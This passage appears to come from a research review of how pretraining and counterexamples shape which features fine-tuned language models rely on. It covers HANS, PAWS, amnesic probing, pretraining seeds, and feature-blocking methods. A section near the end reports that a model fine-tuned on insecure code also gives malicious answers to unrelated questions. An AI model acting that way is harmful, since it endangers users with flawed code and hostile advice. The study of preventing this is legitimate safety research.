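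Across 663 pairs of features, the third set moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. This shift was enough for the classifier to get the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the competing feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats (odds of over 300,000 to 1), which is consistent with the typical shift often being too small to reverse a gap of that size.

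Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The third set had almost no effect when the competing feature was leetspeak, which changes the spelling of the whole passage. A model can therefore be trained on plenty of evidence against a cue and still be unable to recognise the target feature without that cue.

### When counterexamples teach another shortcut

Adding counterexamples can also move a network from one shortcut to another. Jha and colleagues added as many as 100,000 counterexamples of each kind to their dataset of number sequences, where the cue was the presence of a 2. Without counterexamples, the network answered 1 for sequences that contained a 2 and 0 for all others.

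The first roughly 2,000 target-only sequences (about 1% of the data) raised accuracy on target-only test sequences, but accuracy stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither feature. The network had started to answer 1 more often whenever the 2 was missing, whether or not the target feature was present. The target's presence still made about the same difference to how often the network answered 1, so it was not yet using the target more. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence only with more counterexamples.

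Someone who tested the network only on sequences like the added ones would have seen it improve and might have concluded that it was learning the target rule. Jha and colleagues therefore recommend testing every combination of features after adding counterexamples.

Results with cue-only counterexamples followed a similar pattern but varied more. For the two hardest targets, no number of these counterexamples produced high accuracy on target-only sequences, although the network came to classify the other three kinds perfectly. It seems to have answered 1 only when both features were present.

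The two kinds of counterexample could work against each other. For the target "a repeated number anywhere", cue-only examples sometimes made the network worse at target-only sequences when about 1% of the training data was target-only. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network then has enough evidence to stop relying on the cue but not enough to learn the target. It might instead rely on, for example, particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which doesn't help on the test because the test sequences use different numbers.

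How much the counterexamples helped depended heavily on how extractable the target was. When the target was "the sequence contains a 1", the network learned it even with only one cue-only sequence for every 10,000 that had both features. When the target was a number repeated anywhere in the sequence, the network stopped relying on the cue at a ratio of one to one, but it didn't use the target properly unless the data also contained many target-only sequences.

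These were small networks without pretraining, and Jha and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models behave the same way. The RoBERTas pretrained on a million words stopped relying on title case but did not adopt the verb rule, which suggests that models with little pretraining can behave this way.

### Counterexamples in natural language inference

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined whether pretrained models do better on HANS because they generalise from the few counterexamples already in MNLI. They counted 727 of these counterexamples, which are non-entailed pairs where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Earlier counts were 261 and 241, presumably because the teams matched words differently.

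Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as more of MNLI's non-entailed pairs were removed from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most of the pretrained models were close to the chance level of 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, the models must also have been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, which a count of counterexamples with complete overlap leaves out.

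Training for longer also helped. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With longer training, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' experiments. The loss on high-overlap non-entailed pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero. This fits the idea that the number of times a model sees counterexamples matters. Developers who stop training when accuracy on ordinary test data levels off may therefore stop too early.

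*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* approaches the question from the other side, by adding counterexamples. Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise, and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" became a hypothesis that does not follow from it. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. These are some of the results on non-entailed HANS pairs:

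| Type of HANS pair | No added pairs | 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap pairs | 28% | 73% |
| With a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41% | 89% |
| With a clause as object ("The managers heard the secretary resigned") | 2% | 50% |

Accuracy on subject-object swaps themselves rose to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training data. Accuracy also rose on prepositional phrases and object clauses, which the added pairs didn't target. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, but BERT became worse at HANS pairs where high overlap does go with entailment.

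The passive was an exception, possibly because BERT had learned too little about it in pretraining. Even with the largest set of swapped sentences, accuracy on passive HANS pairs was only 13%. Adding passive sentences directly was even less effective, with an accuracy of 1%.

The added pairs also had to be informative about syntax. When Min and colleagues shuffled the words of premises and hypotheses and assigned random labels, BERT did no better than before. These pairs show that word overlap is an unreliable predictor of the label, but they contain no better predictor. BERT could also have kept using the overlap rule for normal sentences, because the shuffled ones look so different.

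McCoy and colleagues had earlier added training pairs built exactly like those in HANS, which also helped BERT. But Min and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to another test of word overlap only for sentences about as long as those in HANS. Counterexamples that are too uniform can therefore teach a model a rule that works only on similar sentences.

Some kinds of counterexample are also harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for judging whether two questions have the same meaning. In this dataset, questions made of the same words usually have the same meaning, with 247 exceptions among 364,000 pairs. The models were then tested on PAWS, where such questions often differ in meaning. A typical pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS, and the larger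 RoBERTa scored 39.5%.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 pairs from each test. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with all the pairs. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and have more complicated structures. These learning curves contain much the same information as a description length, so the comparison supports the extractability account, because the distinction that takes more examples to learn by itself also seems to need more counterexamples. However, the comparison covers only two datasets, and Quora Question Pairs has fewer counterexamples to begin with.

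Training on related tasks at the same time can make existing counterexamples more useful. When BERT trained on several inference datasets alongside the Quora data, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain depended on 228 counterexamples in the Quora data. Removing them reduced accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%.

### Stating the rule in words

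Developers who know which feature they want could also tell the model. The feature-strength study added an instruction to the classifier's prompt, such as one to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. In the large majority of contests, this moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature. It usually helped when that feature would otherwise have lost, and in a model with 27 billion parameters it worked even when the named feature was lying. The instruction had little effect on linear probes, even when they used vectors from passages that came after it in the prompt. It seems to change which information the model uses for its answer more than how the model represents the passage.

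Gao and colleagues wanted the effect to last after the instruction is gone. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering, presents each training example in three ways: by itself, after a correct statement of the rule, and after a misleading one. The model then minimises

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ*(*L*₊ − *γL*₋)

where *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses on the correct answer in those three cases, *λ* sets the influence of the statements, and *γ* is 0.1. The minus sign trains the model to find the correct answer less likely after the misleading statement. With ambiguous data the misleading rule would give that answer too, so this term has to discourage the model from reaching the right answer in the wrong way.

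They tested the method on their 200 ambiguous arithmetic examples. These are the percentages of test answers that followed the intended rule in LLaMA 3.1 8B:

| Training method | Intended rule uses the first number | Intended rule uses the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Correct statement in the training prompts | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Correct statement in the training and test prompts | 76.0% | 81.1% |
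| All three versions, with *L*₋ added instead of subtracted | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Including a statement in the training prompts had little effect by itself, probably because the model could produce every training answer without using it. The contrastive method worked without counterexamples and without a statement in the test prompts. Rewording the statements reduced average accuracy from 97.6% to between 89.9% and 95.3%. With a more complicated pair of arithmetic rules, the model followed the intended rule in only 61.6% of cases after contrastive training, compared with 10.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

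The gains were smaller on tasks closer to real use. In one task, the model chose among five diagnoses for 200 synthetic patients. Half of the records included an early suggestion from someone else, and 30 of those 100 suggestions were wrong, so counterexamples already made up 15% of all 200 records in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, misleading suggestions still reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. With the contrastive method, accuracy under misleading suggestions was 45.2%.

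Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 MNLI pairs with a statement that word overlap is not enough for entailment. Accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 39.2% to 47.5%, still slightly below chance. The statement identifies the shortcut to avoid, but the model must still use sentence structure to determine whether one sentence follows from the other.

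## Is extractability a cause or only a correlate?

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability causes feature use. They measured how extractable each feature was in a pretrained model but never changed it. A third factor could produce the same correlation. For example, pretraining might make subject-verb agreement easy to extract and separately bias the model toward using it, which is close to how Warstadt and colleagues explained their RoBERTa results. In that case, making agreement easier to extract would not change what the model learns from ambiguous data.

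One proposed test is to train a model on an intermediate task before the ambiguous fine-tuning, to make the target feature easier to extract. Parsing is a candidate because earlier work suggests it may make syntactic features easier to extract. If extractability is a cause, the extra training should reduce the number of counterexamples the model needs to learn to use the target feature. No published study appears to have run this test with competing features in a language model. But researchers have found features that are easy to extract and go unused, and they have changed models' representations to see how this affects fine-tuning.

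### Changing how often a skill appears in pretraining

The closest experiment to this proposal, in Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), uses a small transformer and an artificial language. They pretrained the model to count letters in a string, with a marker at the start to indicate which letter to count, and controlled how often each letter came up. They then fine-tuned the model to count just one letter, and built a shortcut into the data by making that letter's count always differ from another letter's by a fixed amount. A model that could count the other letter only had to add a constant to that count.

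When the letter had rarely come up in pretraining, the fine-tuned model did well only if the shortcut was present. Because the experimenters set the frequency, this is evidence that practice in pretraining affects whether a model learns the intended skill or the shortcut. Extractability could explain this effect, but they did not measure description lengths. Accuracy could also explain it, since more practice makes a model more accurate at the skill, and a model that can't count a letter reliably can do little except use the shortcut.

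Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning mostly left pretrained skills in place and added a small adjustment. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour, and a linear probe could still recover the pretrained model's answer from a fine-tuned model that no longer gave it.

### Features that are easy to extract but unused

BERT can also encode a feature more clearly while relying on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied training methods that discourage shortcuts such as word overlap. In these methods, a weak model learns the shortcut, and its predictions change how the main model learns from each example. One method, debiased focal loss, minimises

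*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *p*_b)^γ log *p*_m

Here *N* is the number of examples, and *p*_m and *p*_b are the probabilities that the main model and the weak model give to the correct label. The exponent γ sets the strength of the down-weighting. With γ = 2, an example has 1% of its normal weight if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 49% if that probability is 30%.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect the shortcut in the fine-tuned models' vectors. They report extractability as a compression ratio, so a higher value means that the shortcut is easier to extract. These are some of their results for BERT and MNLI, with accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs as the measure of how well the model resists the shortcut:

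| Model | Word overlap, compression | Word overlap, HANS accuracy | Unbroken stretch, compression | Unbroken stretch, HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Debiased focal loss (best version for unbroken stretches) | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The debiased model relied less on the shortcut, yet a probe could extract it more easily. Mendelson and Belinkov compared the gain in robustness with the gain in compression for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The correlation was positive in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negative (−0.26) for negation words in MNLI, but each correlation covers only six to eight models. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. On another dataset, SNLI, however, two of the methods made word overlap slightly harder to extract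 and still improved accuracy on HANS. One possible reason for the general trend is that a model has to recognise overlapping pairs to treat them with more care.

These results are consistent with the extractability account, which is about the model before fine-tuning. All the fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained BERT, so the shortcut was equally extractable for each of them, and only the training method differed. The results also show that probing a fine-tuned model's vectors is a poor way to tell what that model relies on.

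A model's vectors can also retain features that are of no use in the training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, selected 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose a label. They trained older kinds of sentence encoder on these pairs and probed them for tense. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object, and no encoder's score differed by more than three points between the two kinds of training data.

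Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Their experiments show that a model does not necessarily use a feature that can be probed with high accuracy, but they do not test a choice between two features. Tense was constant in the training data and so predicted nothing, which means the extractability account gives no reason to expect a model to use it.

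### Removing a feature from a finished model

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to remove it and observe what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, such as part of speech, and removed the direction that the classifier had used from each vector:

**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u**

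Here **h** is the original vector and **u** is the direction, scaled to length 1. If **h** = (2, 1) and **u** = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2, so **h**′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of **u** and **h**′ is 0, so the classifier no longer gets information from this direction. A new classifier may find the property in another direction, so they repeated the process until classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

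They then gave the altered vectors to BERT's final layer, which predicts words. In one set of tests, the words were visible in the input, and BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly with the original vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
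| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a feature can be easy to detect and still be unimportant to the layer that receives it.

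The largest drops in the table are unreliable because the method removed so much else. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, from the average of the other vectors to the average of the vectors with that label. LEACE uses a calculation that provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives word accuracy after each procedure:

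| Property | Original method | Random control for the original method | Mean projection | Random control for mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the other two methods, removing any of the properties reduced accuracy more than the random control did, but by 4 to 29 points rather than up to 87. Detailed parts of speech mattered most, even though probes detected broad ones slightly more accurately.

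This is causal evidence that BERT's last layer uses these properties to predict words. It does not show how the properties affect later fine-tuning, because the experimenters altered a trained model without fine-tuning it on a new task. Removing a feature from the vectors once, before fine-tuning, might not show this either, since the model could learn to compute the feature again from the input.

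### A pretraining lottery

Researchers can test whether a representation affects what fine-tuning teaches by changing the representation and then fine-tuning the model. Yang and Park (2026) did this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using small transformers and an artificial map of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text lists distances, angles and other relations between cities, but never the cities' coordinates. A model has to form something like a map to predict these relations.

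In fine-tuning, the model learns to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in a training example are either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, but the test examples mix the two groups. A model with a separate map for each group could fit the training data and still fail on the mixed examples, while a model with one map of the world could solve both.

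Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on new unmixed examples was 0.89, with answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. On mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models scored above 0.205, the threshold Yang and Park set just above the best score from models that had never seen the two groups related in pretraining.

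The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the choice of pretrained model. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models explained 74% of the variance in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their MNLI fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained BERT, so they could not measure this source of variation.

Next, Yang and Park supplied the map themselves. Whenever a city appeared, they added a vector based on its true coordinates to the model's internal vectors, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from having an extra label for each city.

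These runs used a separate implementation with somewhat different pretraining tasks and settings, so the 0.90 can be compared only with the two scores of 0.17, not with the range for the 278 models. The models also received the coordinates during testing, and their accuracy fell to chance or below without them. The experiment shows that fine-tuning generalises well when the right geometry is available throughout, which is more help than pretraining normally provides.

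### Copying vectors and copying outputs

Yang and Park also transferred a representation from one trained model to another. They continued pretraining an unsuccessful model, but with an added loss that pulled its vectors towards those of a successful one, the teacher:

*L* = ‖**h**₅(*x*) − **h**₅,teacher(*x*)‖²

Here **h**₅(*x*) is the model's vector after the fifth of its six layers for an input *x*. They kept this loss during fine-tuning as well. For comparison, they trained the same models to match the teacher's output probabilities instead. These are the results for two unsuccessful models on the mixed examples:

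| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its vectors before fine-tuning only | 0.20, then 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copying its vectors before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Training the models to copy a teacher's outputs brought their predictions closer to the teacher's but did not improve generalisation. Two models can therefore behave similarly after pretraining and still learn different things from fine-tuning.

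The experiment in the third row is close to the kind of test Lovering and colleagues proposed, because it changes the representation before fine-tuning and leaves fine-tuning itself unchanged. Its effect was small, and in model A it faded as fine-tuning continued. These are single runs, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can undo a change made beforehand. An intermediate task might therefore make a feature easier to extract without affecting which rule the model ends up using, because the change doesn't last.

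Copying vectors also worked in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which has ten public versions that differ only in pretraining seed. Yang and Park taught the models facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked which country a person lives in, using people for whom the models had seen only the separate facts.

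The worst version of the 160-million-parameter model scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Copying vectors from a stronger version at layer 10 of 12 raised this to 0.403. A control that pulled the model's vectors at the same layer towards their own original values raised it only to 0.256. With 410 million parameters, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised one weak version from 0.278 to 0.47–0.56 and another from 0.370 to 0.48–0.55. Copying from early layers helped no more than the control. Copying outputs again left the scores close to those from ordinary fine-tuning, even though the models' next-token predictions matched the teacher's 92% to 96% of the time.

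These experiments give strong causal evidence that the geometry of a model's representation affects how well it generalises after fine-tuning. But the city task does not include two competing features, such as the word "the" and the form of the main verb, and Yang and Park did not measure description lengths. Their results make it more plausible that pretrained representations also influence which of two rules a model adopts, though they don't show that relative extractability determines the choice.

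### A probe as a modest predictor

If extractability determined how well the city models generalised, a probe should have picked out the good ones before fine-tuning. Yang and Park trained a linear probe to predict the correct angle from each frozen model's vectors at the point where the answer begins. Seven of the 27 models with the highest probe scores were among the 15 best after fine-tuning, compared with two of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss and the one or two expected in a random group of 27.

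The probe still missed most of the good models. Its correlation with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.32, slightly weaker than pretraining loss's (−0.41). Summaries of the map's shape did worse, with correlations no stronger than 0.16, so Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation makes it good.

Restricting how much each model's vectors could change during fine-tuning improved the probe's predictions, giving a correlation of 0.64. The restriction also made it harder for models with poor representations to fit even the unmixed examples, which they had fitted in ordinary fine-tuning by reshaping their vectors. Such reshaping could help explain why probes on frozen vectors only roughly predicted fine-tuning in the feature-strength study.

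### Blocking a feature during fine-tuning

Experimenters can also prevent a model from using a particular feature while it learns. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Researchers identify directions in the model's internal vectors that correspond to an unwanted concept, then remove them throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training data without them.

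Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model. The training data is code with hidden security flaws, and a model fine-tuned on such code can also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The data fits both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("act like someone with bad intentions"), and the developer wants the model to learn only the narrow rule.

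| Method | Malicious answers to general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two versions of CAFT differ in how the researchers find the directions. Both reduced malicious answers but also lowered performance on the training task, on which the model would score 39.9% without fine-tuning. The figures for malicious answers leave out incoherent ones.

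CAFT comes closer than the city experiments to a competition between rules. It supports the claim that a model relies less on a feature if the corresponding directions are unavailable during fine-tuning. But CAFT removes directions altogether, so it does not test the extractability account's finer claim that a feature which takes 300 bits to extract should lose to one that takes 100 and beat one that takes 900.

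GRASP changes the learning process instead of the vectors. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest pattern in the resulting weight changes, on the assumption that this pattern represents the unwanted feature. It then starts again from the pretrained model and removes that pattern from every update:

**g** ← **g** − ⟨**g**, **uv**ᵀ⟩ **uv**ᵀ

Here **g** is the update to a weight matrix that training would otherwise make, **uv**ᵀ is the unwanted pattern, and the angle brackets measure how much of that pattern is in **g**. The pretrained model keeps everything it had already learned about the feature but can't easily learn to depend on it more. High extractability before fine-tuning is therefore not sufficient for a model to use a feature. The result is still compatible with Lovering and colleagues' measure, which depends on how fast a model learns a feature.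 A feature that was easy to learn in ordinary training might have a much longer codelength if training were restricted in the same way.

Blocking one direction does not always block the feature for long. In one version of their method, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled answers to find the direction. This reduced malicious answers to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but they rose to 3.3% after a second. They attribute the rise to the model finding other directions that represent the same malicious character. A test of extractability would face a similar problem, because a feature made harder to extract in one way may still be available in another.

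### A network simple enough to solve

In large models, any change to one feature may affect others as well. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, avoid this problem by analysing a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own path through two layers. The output is a weighted sum:

*f*(*x*) = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

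Each coefficient *β* comes from multiplying first-layer weights by second-layer weights. After pretraining, the researchers keep what the first layer has learned, reset the second layer to a chosen size, and train the network on a new task. If many sets of coefficients fit the new data, training finds the set with the smallest total penalty. They derive a formula for this penalty, and it can depend on what the network learned in pretraining. In one limiting case it is proportional to

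*Q* = *β*₁²/*a*₁ + *β*₂²/*a*₂ + …

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the sizes of the features' coefficients after pretraining.

Let *x*₁ be the target feature and *x*₂ the cue, each coded as 1 if present and −1 if absent. In ambiguous training data where both always equal the label, any *β*₁ and *β*₂ that sum to 1 fit the data. With *a*₁ = 3 and *a*₂ = 1, the penalty is smallest at *β*₁ = 0.75 and *β*₂ = 0.25. A test example with the target but not the cue then gets an output of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is positive, so the network follows the target. If the values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ were swapped, the output would be −0.5 and the network would follow the cue.

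In this case, changing only the pretrained coefficients changes the rule that the network learns, which is the causal effect that the extractability account needs. The same weights also determine how fast the network learns each feature. At the start of fine-tuning, the coefficient of a feature with larger first-layer weights responds more strongly to errors, so the feature should also have a shorter codelength when learned by itself. Extractability would then be a measure of the weights that determine which rule the network learns, rather than a separate cause.

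But this holds only for some initial weights. If the weights are very large at the start of pretraining, or the researchers reset the second layer to a large value, the penalty becomes *β*₁² + *β*₂² + … and no longer depends on pretraining. In the example, both coefficients would be 0.5, and the network would favour neither feature when the two disagree. If the second layer's initial weights are much larger than the first layer's and the reset value is small, the penalty becomes |*β*₁| + |*β*₂| + …, which favours solutions with few features but also doesn't depend on pretraining. Between these extremes, a network can both reuse pretrained features and favour solutions with few features, but Anguita and colleagues prove that it can't do both fully.

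The relative size of the two layers' initial weights affects fine-tuning but not which function the network learns in pretraining. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs after pretraining and still learn different rules in fine-tuning, much as Yang and Park's models could give mostly the same outputs and generalise differently.

Anguita and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions on an image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of categories. As the theory predicts, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved generalisation after fine-tuning, and larger weights throughout the network made it worse. They did not control which features the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared. They also tested small transformers on modular addition, but not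 models pretrained on natural language. In such models, linguistic features and surface cues share many weights, so training that makes one easier to extract may also change how easily the model learns the other.
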